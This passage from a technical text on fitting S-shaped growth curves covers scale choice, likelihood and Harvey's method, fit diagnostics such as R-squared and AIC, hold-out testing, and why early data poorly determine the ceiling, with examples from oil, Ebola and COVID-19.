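Squaring the gaps gives large ones far more influence than small ones, so it matters whether the program measures them in units or in percentages. Suppose the curve is 10% too high in year 2, when the total is 39, and again in year 12, when the total is 690. The gaps are 3.9 and 69 units, and their squares are about 15 and 4,761, so the later gap counts over 300 times as much. If the program compares logarithms instead, both gaps are about 0.095 and count equally.

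The choice of scale can change which of two curves fits better. Suppose one curve is 20% too high in year 2 and exact in year 12, while another is exact in year 2 and 3% too high in year 12. On the raw scale, the first has the smaller squared error, about 61 against 428. On the logarithmic scale, the second has the smaller squared error, by a factor of nearly 40. The raw scale therefore favours a curve that matches the latest and largest totals, while the logarithmic scale favours one that also matches the early growth.

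The right scale depends on how large the errors are at different levels of the series. The raw scale is appropriate for a company that counts every sale to within a few units, and the logarithmic scale for a national statistical office whose figures are always within about 5%. *A Modified Logistic Model Applied to Human Populations* (Meade, 1988) replaced the assumption that errors are constant in absolute terms with the assumption that they are constant in proportion to size, and the forecasts improved. A local logistic model in *Forecasting with growth curves* (1988) allows for both cases by letting the size of the errors depend on the level of the series.

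Weights are a more flexible way to do the same thing. The program divides each gap by the uncertainty of that observation and squares the result, so doubtful points count for less. Modis considers this the best technique if the forecaster knows the uncertainties, but says that this is rarely possible. When he updated a curve of AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, he found that the old figures had changed by up to 80%.

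Even perfectly accurate counts have an uncertainty in this sense. The number of people who won Nobel prizes during the Second World War is known exactly, but the interruption left it well below the trend. The weights depend on the usual size of such departures from the curve, which the forecaster can only estimate roughly. Franses, in *The Gompertz Curve*, adds that forecasters estimate the weights from the same data they are fitting, and that the choice can affect the forecast. Modis refits each curve with different weights, often heavier on recent years, and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling because fits tend to put it too low. This may be a good habit, but two forecasters who follow it with the same data and program can reach different ceilings.

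### Likelihood and Bayesian fitting

Maximum likelihood requires the forecaster to specify a noise model, a rule for how observations scatter around the curve, whereas least squares leaves its assumptions about error implicit. The program then searches for the parameters that make the observed data most probable. It can estimate the size of the scatter along with K, r and t0.

*Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* (Murphy, Maclaren and Simpson, 2023) compares three noise models. The most common has normally distributed errors of constant size σ. The logarithm of the likelihood is then -S/(2σ²) plus terms that don't involve the curve, where S is the sum of squared residuals. The most likely curve is therefore the one with the smallest S, which is the curve found by nonlinear least squares. This noise model allows impossible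 values. If the curve gives a total of 18 and σ is 20, for example, the model produces negative totals quite often.

The second model multiplies the curve by a log-normal error, which keeps the result positive. Maximising its likelihood is the same as least squares on the logarithms. The third model uses the Poisson distribution for counts, so the typical error is the square root of the expected number. A flow of 9 a year then varies by about 3, or 33%, and a flow of 100 by about 10, or 10%. Small counts get less weight than on a logarithmic scale and more than on the raw scale, which is often a reasonable compromise for infections or sales.

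Murphy and colleagues use a profile likelihood to see which ceilings the data allow. The forecaster fixes the ceiling K at one value, refits r and t0, and records how probable the data are under the best-fitting curve. Repeating this for many values of K produces the profile. The data determine the ceiling well if the profile has a sharp peak, but if it is nearly flat over a wide range of K, very different ceilings fit almost equally well.

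Epidemiologists used such methods early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Epilocal* (2020), a tool for monitoring local outbreaks, fits a logistic curve to cumulative cases by maximising a Poisson likelihood. The Poisson model suits new cases better than running totals, because each total includes all the earlier cases. *Nowcasting COVID-19 incidence indicators during the Italian first outbreak* (2020) uses a Richards curve for the expected counts and adds a constant baseline, because the daily figures settled at a low level instead of falling to zero. A curve without a baseline can't reproduce that tail under any noise model, and fitting it to the tail may worsen the fit to the rest of the series, including the peak.

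Bayesian fitting adds a prior, a statement of which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives a probability for every combination of K, r and t0. This is most useful when the series is short and the forecaster has outside knowledge of the ceiling, such as the number of households. It also handles lopsided uncertainty about the ceiling, which can't be lower than the total already reached but may be far higher.

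Bewley and Griffiths (2001) tested the approach on yearly data for the spread of compact discs in twelve countries, using three variants of the logistic curve. The Bayesian forecasts were more accurate than those from classical fitting, and the width and asymmetry of their intervals matched the outcomes better. This is good evidence, but it covers only one product.

### Harvey's method

Errors that persist from year to year are a problem for every method that fits a curve to the totals. If electricity consumption is above the curve this year, it will probably be above it next year too, but least squares treats the two errors as unrelated. Franses cites a study of tractors in Spain in which each error carried over almost completely into the next year.

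In 1984 the econometrician Andrew Harvey proposed modelling the increments instead. The slope of a logistic curve can be written as

dN/dt = (r/K) N² exp(-r(t - t0))

and taking logarithms gives

ln(dN/dt) = 2 ln N + δ - rt

where δ is a constant that combines K, r and t0. With yearly data, the forecaster divides each increase by the square of the previous year's total, takes the logarithm, and regresses the result on time. The line falls by r each year. No ceiling is necessary for this, and errors in the increase count in percentage terms.

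To forecast, one adds the increase that the equation predicts to the latest actual total, uses the new total to predict the next increase, and so on. The increases eventually shrink towards zero, and the level at which the total settles is the forecast ceiling. Because the forecast starts from the latest observation, it avoids the jump that occurs when a fitted S-curve passes above or below the last data point.

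Mohamed and Bodger, in *A Comparison of Logistic and Harvey Models for Electricity Consumption*, applied Harvey's method to New Zealand's yearly consumption from 1943 to 1999. They checked whether errors persisted from year to year using the Durbin-Watson statistic, which is near 2 when successive errors are unrelated and near 0 when each error is almost the same as the last. For household consumption, the statistic was 0.35 with an ordinary logistic fit and 1.96 with Harvey's method. For total consumption, the average error fell from 4.1% to 2.6%. Some of that improvement is automatic, because Harvey's equation predicts each year from the actual figure for the year before.

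Mohamed and Bodger also tried a more general model that estimates the coefficient of ln N from the data instead of fixing it at 2. A coefficient of 2 gives a logistic curve, and 1 gives a Gompertz curve. The estimate for total consumption was 1.08, so these data were much closer to a Gompertz curve. When they withheld between 1 and 19 years of data and forecast them, the general model was the most accurate for total consumption up to 14 years ahead. The ordinary logistic did better beyond that, and it was the best overall for non-household consumption. A model with well-behaved errors therefore does not necessarily give a better long-range forecast.

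The method fails when the total falls, because a negative increase has no logarithm. Franses suggests treating such years as missing or interpolating them, but thinks that if there are many, the forecaster should question whether growth follows an S-curve. For cumulative series, whose totals never fall, the method fails only in periods when nothing is added, because zero has no logarithm either.

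The original method assumes that r and δ stay constant. *Time Series Models Based on Growth Curves with Applications to Forecasting Coronavirus* (Harvey and Kattuman) relaxed this by letting the time trend in the logarithm of the growth rate change as new data arrive. *Forecasting epidemic trajectories* (Ashby, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for a Gompertz curve, on which the logarithm of the growth rate is a straight line in time. A Kalman filter updates the line's level and slope after each observation. When the line turns clearly upwards, the program signals a new wave and restarts the running total from zero.

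How fast the line adapts depends on the ratio of real changes in the trend to random noise. The program can estimate this ratio by maximum likelihood, but for coronavirus data Ashby and colleagues set it from experience. A high value makes the forecast respond quickly to a turn in the epidemic, but also to a few days of odd reporting. A low value makes it respond slowly to both. They recommend the models for short-term forecasts. Because the trend keeps changing, it can follow an epidemic well from week to week, but its latest position is a poor guide to the eventual ceiling.

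## Judging whether the fit is good

A fitting program returns a best curve even when every candidate is poor. Forecasters usually judge the result by R-squared (R²), which compares the curve's squared errors with those of a flat line drawn at the average of the data:

R² = 1 - Σ(N_i - N(t_i))² / Σ(N_i - average)²

A curve that passes through every point scores 1, and one that does no better than the flat line scores 0.

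### Why R-squared hardly discriminates

A growing series starts far below its average and ends far above it. A flat line at the average therefore fits so badly that almost any rising curve has a high R² by comparison. In the running example, even a straight line through the 13 totals has an R² of 0.91, although it gives a total of minus 90 in year 0.

Fitting the S-curve directly to the totals by least squares, adjusting only r and t0, also gives a score above 0.99 for each of the three ceilings tried in the logit regression.

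| Ceiling | Fitted midpoint | R² | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | year 8.8 | 0.996 | 2,430 |
| 1,000 | year 10.0 | 0.9999 | 48 |
| 1,500 | year 12.3 | 0.997 | 2,080 |

The squared errors are more than 40 times as large with either wrong ceiling as with the right one. R² barely changes, because it divides the squared errors by a total variation of about 643,000.

American oil production gives a similar result. Cleveland and Kaufmann (1991) fitted logistic curves to the record up to 1988, assuming ultimate totals between 160 and 250 billion barrels. The UK Energy Research Centre reports that adjusted R² varied only between 0.9880 and 0.9909 across that range. The adjustment penalises extra parameters, so it doesn't affect comparisons between curves with the same number of parameters. But the curve with the lowest total peaks at 80 billion barrels of cumulative output, and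 the one with the highest peaks at 125 billion. Cavallo (2004) rebuilt the data Hubbert had used in 1956 and found that R² stayed between 0.9946 and 0.9991 for totals from 150 to 600 billion barrels.

Changing the type of curve has the same effect. Wiorkowski (1981) fitted the American record with a generalised Richards curve and with a Weibull curve, an S-shape from probability theory. The two fitted equally well, but one implied an ultimate total of 445 billion barrels and the other 235 billion. J. M. Ryan, a critic of Hubbert's method, had explained in 1966 that a curve with three adjustable constants will match most steadily rising series, so a close match is no basis for a long extrapolation. Hubbert replied that the data could not justify much higher totals, but the UK Energy Research Centre did not find this answer wholly convincing.

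The Centre fitted a logistic and a Gompertz curve to oil discoveries in each of ten regions. The two curves' R² values differed by an average of 0.001, but their ceilings differed by an average of 59% of the oil discovered in the region by 2007. In the most extreme region, the logistic ceiling was 157% of the oil discovered by then and the Gompertz ceiling was 519%, though their R² values were 0.987 and 0.988.

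A high R² doesn't rule out an implausible ceiling. When the UK Energy Research Centre fitted a logistic curve to the world's cumulative oil production up to 2007, R² was 0.999, but the fitted ceiling was 39% below the amount of oil already discovered. R² also gives no special weight to the latest years, which matter most for a forecast. After 2002 the fitted curve fell further below actual production each year, but this had almost no effect on R².

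### False precision from running totals

Fitting software also reports a confidence interval for each parameter. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The usual formulas achieve this only if the errors are independent, and the errors in a running total generally are not.

Suppose the errors in the yearly additions are independent and have a typical size of s. The total after n years contains all n errors, so its typical error is s√n. The totals after m years and after n years share the first m errors, so their errors have a correlation of √(m/n). For years 11 and 12 this is 0.96, so if the total is too high in year 11, it is very likely too high in year 12 as well. Ordinary least squares nevertheless treats the two errors as independent. It also underestimates the noise, because a running total is much smoother than the yearly additions.

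This problem affects totals built by adding up a flow, such as cumulative cases, sales or barrels. It does not affect census totals, because each census counts the population afresh and its mistakes do not automatically carry over to the next.

King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) measured the effect by simulation in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*. They generated 500 artificial outbreaks, each 39 weeks long, at each of three levels of measurement noise. They fitted an epidemic model without random variation to the weekly cases and, separately, to the running totals. They used each fit to estimate the basic reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects at the start of an outbreak.

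The estimates were about right on average with either kind of data, but with running totals, the 99% intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. The fits to running totals also greatly underestimated the measurement noise, whereas the fits to weekly cases estimated it correctly. The model was not a logistic curve, but a logistic fit to the same totals would have the same problem, because it comes from treating accumulated errors as independent.

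Studies of the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in late 2013 show the same pattern. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 modelling studies and found 16 country-level estimates of the reproduction number with 95% intervals. The median interval was about 85% narrower for the 11 models fitted to cumulative counts than for the five fitted to weekly or similar counts. With so few models, other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But the direction of the difference matches the simulation, and adding up the same cases could not make the estimates more accurate.

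Liu and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to cumulative Ebola cases in West Africa up to 3 May 2015 and estimated a ceiling, or final total, of 25,794, with a 95% interval from 25,630 to 25,958. By 14 June, the reported total was already 26,742. The estimate was off by less than 4%, which is respectable, but the interval extended only 0.6% to either side of it.

King and colleagues recommend never fitting models to accumulated data. For a logistic forecast, this means fitting the bell curve to the flow, or using a method that models the increments, such as Harvey's. Smoothing the flow before fitting brings the problem back, because successive averages share data. Two successive five-year averages, for example, share four of their five values. Hubbert and later oil forecasters often replaced yearly discoveries with a running average.

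Fitting yearly amounts instead of the running total removes the correlation between errors that comes from adding up, but errors in neighbouring years may still be correlated for other reasons. They remained strongly correlated when the UK Energy Research Centre fitted a bell-shaped curve to the world's yearly oil production. The estimated ceiling was 28% higher than in the fit to cumulative production, but it was still only 79% of the oil already discovered, and the fitted curve had passed its peak while actual production was still rising.

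### Residuals in time order

A residual is the gap between an observation and the fitted curve. If the curve has the right shape, the residuals should scatter above and below zero without a pattern. Plotting them in time order is the simplest way to see whether they instead stay on one side of zero for long stretches.

In the running example, the fit with a ceiling of 1,500 has an R² of 0.997, but its residuals have a clear pattern. The data are below the curve from year 0 to year 7, above it from year 8 to year 11, and 27 units below it in year 12. That last gap is the largest, and it shows that growth is slowing sooner than it does in the fitted curve. With a ceiling of 800, the pattern is reversed, and the last total is 33 units above the curve. With the correct ceiling, the residuals change sign repeatedly and none is larger than four units.

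The Durbin-Watson statistic measures how closely each residual is related to the next. It is the sum of the squared changes from one residual to the next, divided by the sum of the squared residuals, and is near 2 when errors are unrelated. In the example it is 0.5 with a ceiling of 800, 2.3 with 1,000 and 0.7 with 1,500. The statistic covers only neighbouring observations, is often inconclusive, and is invalid if the model uses the previous value of the series to predict the next. An autocorrelation plot shows how strongly residuals one, two, three or more periods apart are related.

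A pattern in the residuals may mean that the curve has the wrong shape or that some outside influence pushed growth off it for several years. The pattern alone doesn't show which. Robert Kaufmann (1991) tried to separate the two for oil production in the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii. He fitted a logistic curve, then used oil prices and the limits that Texas regulators set on output to explain the deviations from it. These influences accounted for most of the variation that the curve had missed between 1947 and 1985. A forecaster who uses such a model must forecast prices and regulation too.

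Residuals without a pattern don't prove that the estimated ceiling is good either. When the UK Energy Research Centre added the previous year's production to its model of world oil output, nearly all the serial correlation in the residuals disappeared. But the ultimate total no longer appeared in the equation, and one parameter had a standard error seven times its estimate. A time-series model with no ceiling seemed to fit just as well.

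If a model includes random variation, a forecaster can also simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with the real series. King and colleagues did this for Ebola, using the correlation between one week's cases and the next. In Guinea and Liberia, the real series had a higher correlation than nearly all of 500 simulated series, so the model did not describe those outbreaks well. The model for Sierra Leone passed this test but did worse on more demanding ones. The result depends on which feature of the data the forecaster compares.

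### Information criteria and leave-one-out scores

Information criteria charge a curve for its extra parameters, which usually improve the fit whether or not they mean anything. The best known is Akaike's, or AIC. For a least-squares fit with n observations, k parameters and a sum of squared errors S, it is

AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2k

apart from a constant that is the same for every model. The model with the lowest value is the preferred one.

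AIC uses the logarithm of the squared errors, so it reflects the ratio between two models' squared errors, which is hard to see in R². In the running example, AIC is about 50 points worse for models with the wrong ceilings than for the model with the right one. A gap of 10 is usually enough to reject a model.

This sensitivity is a weakness when errors are correlated. In Cleveland and Kaufmann's fits, the unexplained share of the variation was 1.20% at one extreme and 0.91% at the other, a ratio of 1.32. Each observation would therefore add 0.28 to the gap in AIC, and 50 years of data would produce a gap of 14. A gap that large would be decisive if the errors were independent, but if each year's error largely repeats the last, the record contains far fewer than 50 independent observations and the evidence is weaker. AIC would then overstate the certainty of the choice between ceilings, even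 though the small change in R² makes them look more alike than they are.

Liu and colleagues tested AIC on simulated data. On a series generated from a Richards curve, the Richards model scored best at 231, compared with 241 for the Gompertz and 260 for the logistic. On a series generated from a Gompertz curve, the Gompertz model scored best by more than 100 points. Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under each model, led to the same choices. However, both series covered nearly the whole curve, which makes choosing a model much easier than it is before the peak.

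AIC only ranks the candidate curves against each other, so the best of them may still be poor. On real Ebola data, AIC favoured the Richards curve for Liberia and Sierra Leone and the logistic for West Africa as a whole, but the epidemic soon overshot the interval from the West Africa fit.

AIC scores can also reveal a faulty fit. The Richards curve includes the logistic as a special case, so its best fit is at least as good as the logistic's, and its one extra parameter can make its AIC at most 2 higher. For West Africa, Liu and colleagues report an AIC of about 5,400 for the Richards and 5,200 for the logistic, so the Richards figure can't come from its best fit. AIC can only be used to compare models of the same data, so it can't be used to decide whether to fit the totals or the yearly flow.

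Leave-one-out scores test prediction more directly. The forecaster removes one observation, refits the curve to the rest, predicts the missing value, and repeats this for every observation. A model with too many parameters tends to predict badly because it fits the noise in the remaining observations. The procedure also shows whether the ceiling depends heavily on a single observation, often the latest one.

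For a growth curve, though, filling a gap is much easier than forecasting. In the running example, the total in year 8 is 312. The average of the totals in years 7 and 9 is 318, so someone who knew nothing about S-curves could have estimated the year 8 total to within 2%. Only leaving out the last observation requires a forecast, and only for one year ahead.

### Hold-out tests from successive dates

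A hold-out test resembles real forecasting more closely. The forecaster fits the curve to the early part of the series and scores the forecast against the later part. The result may depend on where the series was cut, so the forecaster should repeat the test with several cut-off dates.

The forecast also needs a naive benchmark that assumes no S-curve. One such benchmark repeats the latest yearly addition indefinitely. Another assumes that additions will keep changing by the same amount as in the latest year. If the logistic curve isn't more accurate than these benchmarks, fitting it hasn't improved the forecast.

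The table applies this to the running example. For each starting year, a Hubbert line through all earlier points gives r and K, and the forecast starts from the latest actual total. Each error is the average miss in the yearly additions up to year 12.

| Forecast made in | Fitted ceiling | Logistic error | Error if additions stay level | Error if additions keep changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | 538 | 38 | 41 | 17 |
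| Year 9 | 977 | 3 | 5 | 23 |

In year 6 the logistic curve fits the past with an R² of 0.999, but it forecasts that additions will peak in year 8 and fall to 33 by year 12, when the actual figure is 88. This forecast barely beats the first benchmark and does much worse than the second. The forecast made in year 9 beats both. A forecaster would trust the curve too much after testing it only from year 9, and might reject it altogether after testing it only from year 6.

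Fits made in years 6, 7, 8 and 9 give ceilings of 538, 673, 892 and 977. When each new observation raises the ceiling this much, the latest estimate is unlikely to be final, regardless of the interval the software reports.

R² does not show whether the estimated ceiling is stable. The UK Energy Research Centre refitted its oil discovery curves with data ending in successive years from 1985 to 2007. In one region, the Gompertz ceiling changed between the first and last fits by about 20 times the oil discovered there by 2007, while R² hardly changed. The logistic and Gompertz ceilings both stayed within 10% of discoveries in only three of the ten regions.

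Even this test was too easy, as the Centre acknowledged, because it cut the series off at earlier dates but used the sizes of oil fields as geologists estimated them in 2007. A forecaster in 1985 would have had older and generally lower estimates. A fair test uses the figures available on the date of the forecast. This matters for epidemics too, because case counts are revised. Sierra Leone's reported Ebola total went from 3,896 to 5,235 and then down to 4,759 within eleven days in 2014.

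The test should also cover as long a period as the real forecast. In Chretien and colleagues' review, the percentage error of Ebola forecasts grew by 29% for each additional week ahead. Mohamed and Bodger found that the best model of New Zealand's electricity use changed with the length of the forecast. Good results one year ahead are therefore weak evidence for a peak forecast ten years ahead.

Hold-out tests have limits that better design can't remove. Tests from neighbouring dates overlap, so ten of them give much less evidence than ten independent tests. If the forecaster tries many curves and keeps the one with the best score, that score is no longer a fair estimate of future error. And a forecaster can't test a peak forecast on a series that hasn't peaked, so they can test the method only on completed series of a similar kind, and must argue that those series are similar.

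### When no curve clearly wins

In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), Meade and Islam collected 29 models from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when growth is fastest. Their simulations showed that fit alone is an inadequate guide to the right model.

Even when they added evidence on the stability of the models, they found it easier to identify a plausible class than the best model within it. They called the policy of picking the right model and then forecasting with it "difficult, if not impossible, to put into practice" (quoted by Sandberg and colleagues). A forecaster with a real series is in a worse position, because the true process may not be among the 29 models.

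They therefore recommended combining forecasts from several models, and the combinations tended to beat their component models. This agrees with a much larger literature. Clemen (1989) reviewed it in *Combining forecasts* and concluded that combining can improve accuracy substantially, and that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones.

Averaging forecasts helps partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Wiorkowski's two oil totals average 340 billion barrels. If the true total were 300 billion, the two forecasts would be wrong by 145 and 65 billion, or 105 billion on average, while the combined forecast would be wrong by only 40 billion. If the true total were 200 billion, below both forecasts, the combined forecast would be wrong by 140 billion, the same as the average of the two separate errors. A combined forecast can be less accurate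 than the best forecast in it, but its error is never larger than the average of the separate errors, and the forecaster seldom knows in advance which forecast is best.

If two bell curves peak twenty years apart, their average may have a long flat top or even two peaks. A single date taken from it would hide the disagreement, so it is better to report the individual dates as well. Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the curves share. Fits to unfinished growth tend to put the ceiling too low, and if all the curves do this, their average will be too low as well.

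## How much of the curve must be seen before the ceiling is known

A logistic fit to early data usually estimates the growth constant r well and the ceiling K poorly, because early growth is nearly exponential. The ceiling affects the data only by slowing growth, and this effect is slight until the total reaches a substantial fraction of K. The date of peak growth depends on K, so it is also uncertain.

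### Three readings and small errors

A parameter is structurally identifiable if its value could be determined from perfect data, and practically identifiable if it can be determined from the limited, noisy data a forecaster has. The parameters of growth curves are generally structurally identifiable. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues, 2025) examines several curves, including the Gompertz, the Richards and a generalised logistic. For each, it derives an equation containing only the number of new cases and its rates of change. The coefficients of that equation, together with the observed cases, determine all the parameters, so the ceiling could be calculated from an error-free record at any stage of growth.

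For the ordinary logistic curve, three error-free totals are enough. Taking reciprocals of the logistic formula gives

1/N(t) = 1/K + (1/K) exp(-r(t - t0))

so 1/N falls exponentially towards 1/K. Suppose a forecaster has three totals at equal intervals, with reciprocals u0, u1 and u2. The drop from u1 to u2 is smaller than the drop from u0 to u1 by the factor exp(-r × interval), which gives r. Eliminating r and t0 then gives

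1/K = (u0u2 - u1²) / (u0 + u2 - 2u1)

In the running example (K = 1,000, r = 0.4, t0 = 10), the totals in years 0, 4 and 8 are 17.99, 83.17 and 310.03. Their reciprocals are 0.055598, 0.012023 and 0.003226. The top of the fraction is 0.00003478 and the bottom is 0.03478, so 1/K is 0.001, which gives the correct K of 1,000. But rounding the three totals to whole numbers changes the answer to 1,019.

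Larger errors in the readings make the estimated ceiling far less reliable. The table shows the lowest and highest ceilings, with their midpoints, when some readings are 5% too high or too low.

| Years of the readings | Share of the ceiling reached | Readings with a 5% error | Fitted ceiling | Fitted midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | 8% | last | 332 to no ceiling | year 6.7 to never |
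| 0, 4, 8 | 31% | last | 790 to 1,320 | year 9.3 to 10.8 |
| 0, 4, 8 | 31% | last two, in opposite directions | 626 to 3,141 | year 8.3 to 13.8 |
| 4, 10, 16 | 92% | last | 935 to 1,067 | year 9.7 to 10.3 |
| 4, 10, 16 | 92% | last two, in opposite directions | 920 to 1,099 | year 9.3 to 10.7 |

The first row has no upper limit because growth has barely slowed by year 4. The total multiplies by 2.18 from year 0 to year 2 and by 2.12 from year 2 to year 4. If the last reading is just 2.5% too high, the two factors become equal and growth looks purely exponential. With a larger error, growth appears to speed up, and no logistic curve passes through the readings.

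With readings up to year 8, opposite errors of 5% can make the estimated ceiling 37% too low or more than 200% too high, a fivefold range. The same errors move the estimate of r only between 0.375 and 0.425. The estimated midpoint varies less than the ceiling, because each doubling of the ceiling delays it by only about 1.7 years. It still ranges from year 8.3 to year 13.8, which is of little use to someone in year 8 who wants to know when growth will peak.

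Three readings are an extreme case, and a longer series would average out some of the error. But extra readings from early in the curve help much less than later ones.

### Why early data reveal so little about the ceiling

For a fixed starting size and a fixed r, a small percentage change in K changes the total at time t by that percentage multiplied by

(N/K)(1 - exp(-rt))

where t counts from the starting date. Once growth is well under way, this factor is close to the share of the ceiling already reached. In the example, a ceiling 10% higher raises the total by 0.6% in year 4, by 2.8% in year 8 and by 9.1% in year 16. An observation in year 4 would have to be accurate to within about half a percent to distinguish a ceiling of 1,000 from one of 1,100.

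The ceiling and the midpoint can also compensate for each other. As Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation*, point out, early logistic growth is approximately

N(t) ≈ K exp(-r t0) exp(rt)

Early data therefore determine r and the product K exp(-r t0), but not K and t0 separately, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give the same product. In the example, the product is 18.3 for a ceiling of 500 and a midpoint at year 8.3, a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint at year 10, or a ceiling of 2,000 and a midpoint at year 11.7. These three curves have totals of 38, 39 and 40 in year 2, and 77, 83 and 87 in year 4. They separate clearly only later, with totals of 237, 310 and 367 in year 8. A fitting program can narrow the early gaps further by adjusting r.

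Sandberg and colleagues calculated the squared error for every combination of the ceiling K and the midpoint t0 as more of a slightly noisy curve became available. At first, a wide range of combinations fitted about equally well. With more data, the good fits formed a long, narrow band, along which a higher ceiling went with a later midpoint. The band shrank to a single best point only when the data covered enough of the curve. They also cite work by Aidan Daly and colleagues, who found that early observations of a growth curve are sensitive to the growth rate r and largely insensitive to K, and that this reverses after the midpoint.

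The best time to collect data depends on which parameter the forecaster wants to estimate. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), simulated observations from the early and middle part of a logistic curve gave tighter estimates of the growth rate r and the starting size than the same number of observations spread over the whole curve, but they left an extremely wide range of possible values for the ceiling. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) reports a similar result for data simulated from a tumour growth model, where observations from the first five days determined the logistic curve's growth constant but not its ceiling.

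The latest observations contain most of the information about slowing, so one bad value at the end of the series can ruin the forecast. Faranda and colleagues tested this on French COVID-19 cases from 4 to 20 March 2020. Dropping days from the end changed the logistic fits much more than dropping days from the beginning. R² was above 0.99 in every fit, and the confidence intervals were no wider than the line on the graph.

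They then refitted the curve 100 times, each time replacing the last total with a random value that typically differed from the reported figure by 20%. For the United Kingdom, which was at an early stage, the forecasts varied so widely that they showed little except that cases were growing exponentially. The forecasts varied less for Italy, where the epidemic was further along. Changing the first or a middle observation in the same way had very little effect. An error of 20% is large for a running total, but new outbreaks often have reporting problems of that size.

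Even data that reach the midpoint can look exponential if they are noisy enough. In the example, an exponential that grows about 32% a year (a growth constant of 0.28) and reaches 515 in year 10 stays within 17 units of the logistic curve from year 0 to year 10. A forecaster could tell the two curves apart if the data had errors of three units, but would find it difficult with errors of 20. By year 15, the exponential reaches about 2,090 and the logistic curve only 881.

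### When growth slows by another rule

So far the data have come from an exact logistic curve, and errors in the data were the only difficulty. Sandberg and colleagues show that the problem is deeper when the forecaster doesn't know the rule by which growth slows. They write the growth equation as

dN/dt = r H(N) N

where H is a damping function. It equals 1 when N is zero and falls to zero at the ceiling. For the logistic curve, H is the straight line 1 - N/K.

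Dividing the proportional growth rate by r gives H, so observations up to a total of 300 show H only up to 300. The ceiling is the total at which H reaches zero, and growth peaks at the total where H(N) × N is greatest. Before the peak, both totals lie beyond the data. A logistic fit fills in the rest of H by assuming that it continues as a straight line. Any apparent precision in the resulting ceiling comes from that assumption, and Sandberg and colleagues call it "spurious certainty".

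For their most extreme example, they use the damping function

H(N) = min(1, 2 - 2N/K)

which stays at 1 until the total reaches half the ceiling and then falls in a straight line to zero. Growth is exactly exponential for the first half. Two such curves with the same start and the same r, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 5,000, are identical until the total reaches 500. Unlimited error-free data from before that point could not distinguish them. The slope rises exponentially up to half the ceiling and begins to fall immediately afterwards, so there is no earlier slowing to warn of the peak.

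Few real processes have such a sharp corner, though Sandberg and colleagues think these functions can roughly approximate many of them. Their other examples need no abrupt change in growth. In one set, the curves follow the same logistic path up to the midpoint, after which H falls more steeply in some than in others. When the curves are scaled to the running example, growth peaks at a total of 500 in all of them, but their ceilings are 1,000, 833, 750 and 667. So even perfect data up to the peak do not determine the ceiling without an assumption about what follows.

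This can happen when groups of people differ. The first buyers of a new technology are often enthusiasts, whose purchases may reveal little about how the more cautious majority will behave. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an infection in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%, using two different combinations of immunity and incubation period. The two outbreaks had the same case curve for 18 days and then diverged strongly. From the case curves alone, a forecaster on day 18 would have made the same forecast for both and been badly wrong about at least one.

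Interventions also change the damping during growth. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied an epidemic model in which people move into and out of confinement. Confinement bends the curve of cases downwards even when it is too weak to stop the epidemic, in which case cases still grow exponentially, but more slowly. Fitting the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, they found a 26% probability that the measures in force would produce a peak. Active cases did peak, around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the outcome doesn't show whether the 26% was right.

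Castro and colleagues also fitted the model to error-free artificial data and still got a wide range of possible futures. Although three perfect readings determine a logistic curve, their fitting method allowed for noise of unknown size, as a forecaster with real data would have to. In their abstract, they answer the question of whether anyone can precisely forecast the turning point with "No, they can't". That is justified for a precise date, but a probability such as 26% is still a forecast and may be useful.

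The standard equations for epidemics, which divide people into susceptible, infectious and recovered, have a similar weakness. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) analysed them mathematically in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* and concluded that accurate parameter estimates are difficult to obtain well before the peak. A model with a realistic mechanism therefore still needs later data.

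### Is half the curve enough?

The best-known answer to how much data a logistic fit needs comes from a simulation study by Modis and Alain Debecker, described in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994). They generated points along known S-curves, added random errors, and tried to recover the original curves. Across some 35,000 fits, they varied the size of the errors and the portion of the curve that the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence.

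In his 2007 article, Modis gives the confidence as 95% for the same errors. The lower figure, 90%, is probably right, because it appears in the abstract of the original study, and *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), a collection of excerpts from his 1992 book *Prediction*, gives the rule as "nine times out of ten". At 90% confidence, the expected share of failures is one in ten, twice the share at 95%.

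The rule is plausible for data that really are logistic. In the running example, readings in years 0, 5 and 10 cover the first half of the growth. An error of up to 10% in the last reading alone can put the estimated ceiling anywhere from 772 to 1,323. With more than three readings, some of the errors would cancel, so an uncertainty of about 20% seems reasonable.

But every simulated series came from the same kind of S-curve that Debecker and Modis then fitted, so the 20% covers errors in the data, not the possibility that growth follows another curve. For an exact Gompertz curve, the Hubbert line at peak flow gives only 74% of the true ceiling. That 26% error exceeds the 20% even with perfect data.

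The rule is also hard to apply, because a forecaster can't know that the data cover half of the curve without knowing the ceiling. Modis's later wording refers to half of the fitted curve, which is easier to apply but less safe, because a fitted ceiling that is too low makes the data look more complete than they are. In the example, with readings up to year 8 and the less favourable errors of 5%, the fitted ceiling is 626 and the last reading is 295. The data therefore appear to cover 47% of the growth, when the true total is 31% of the true ceiling.

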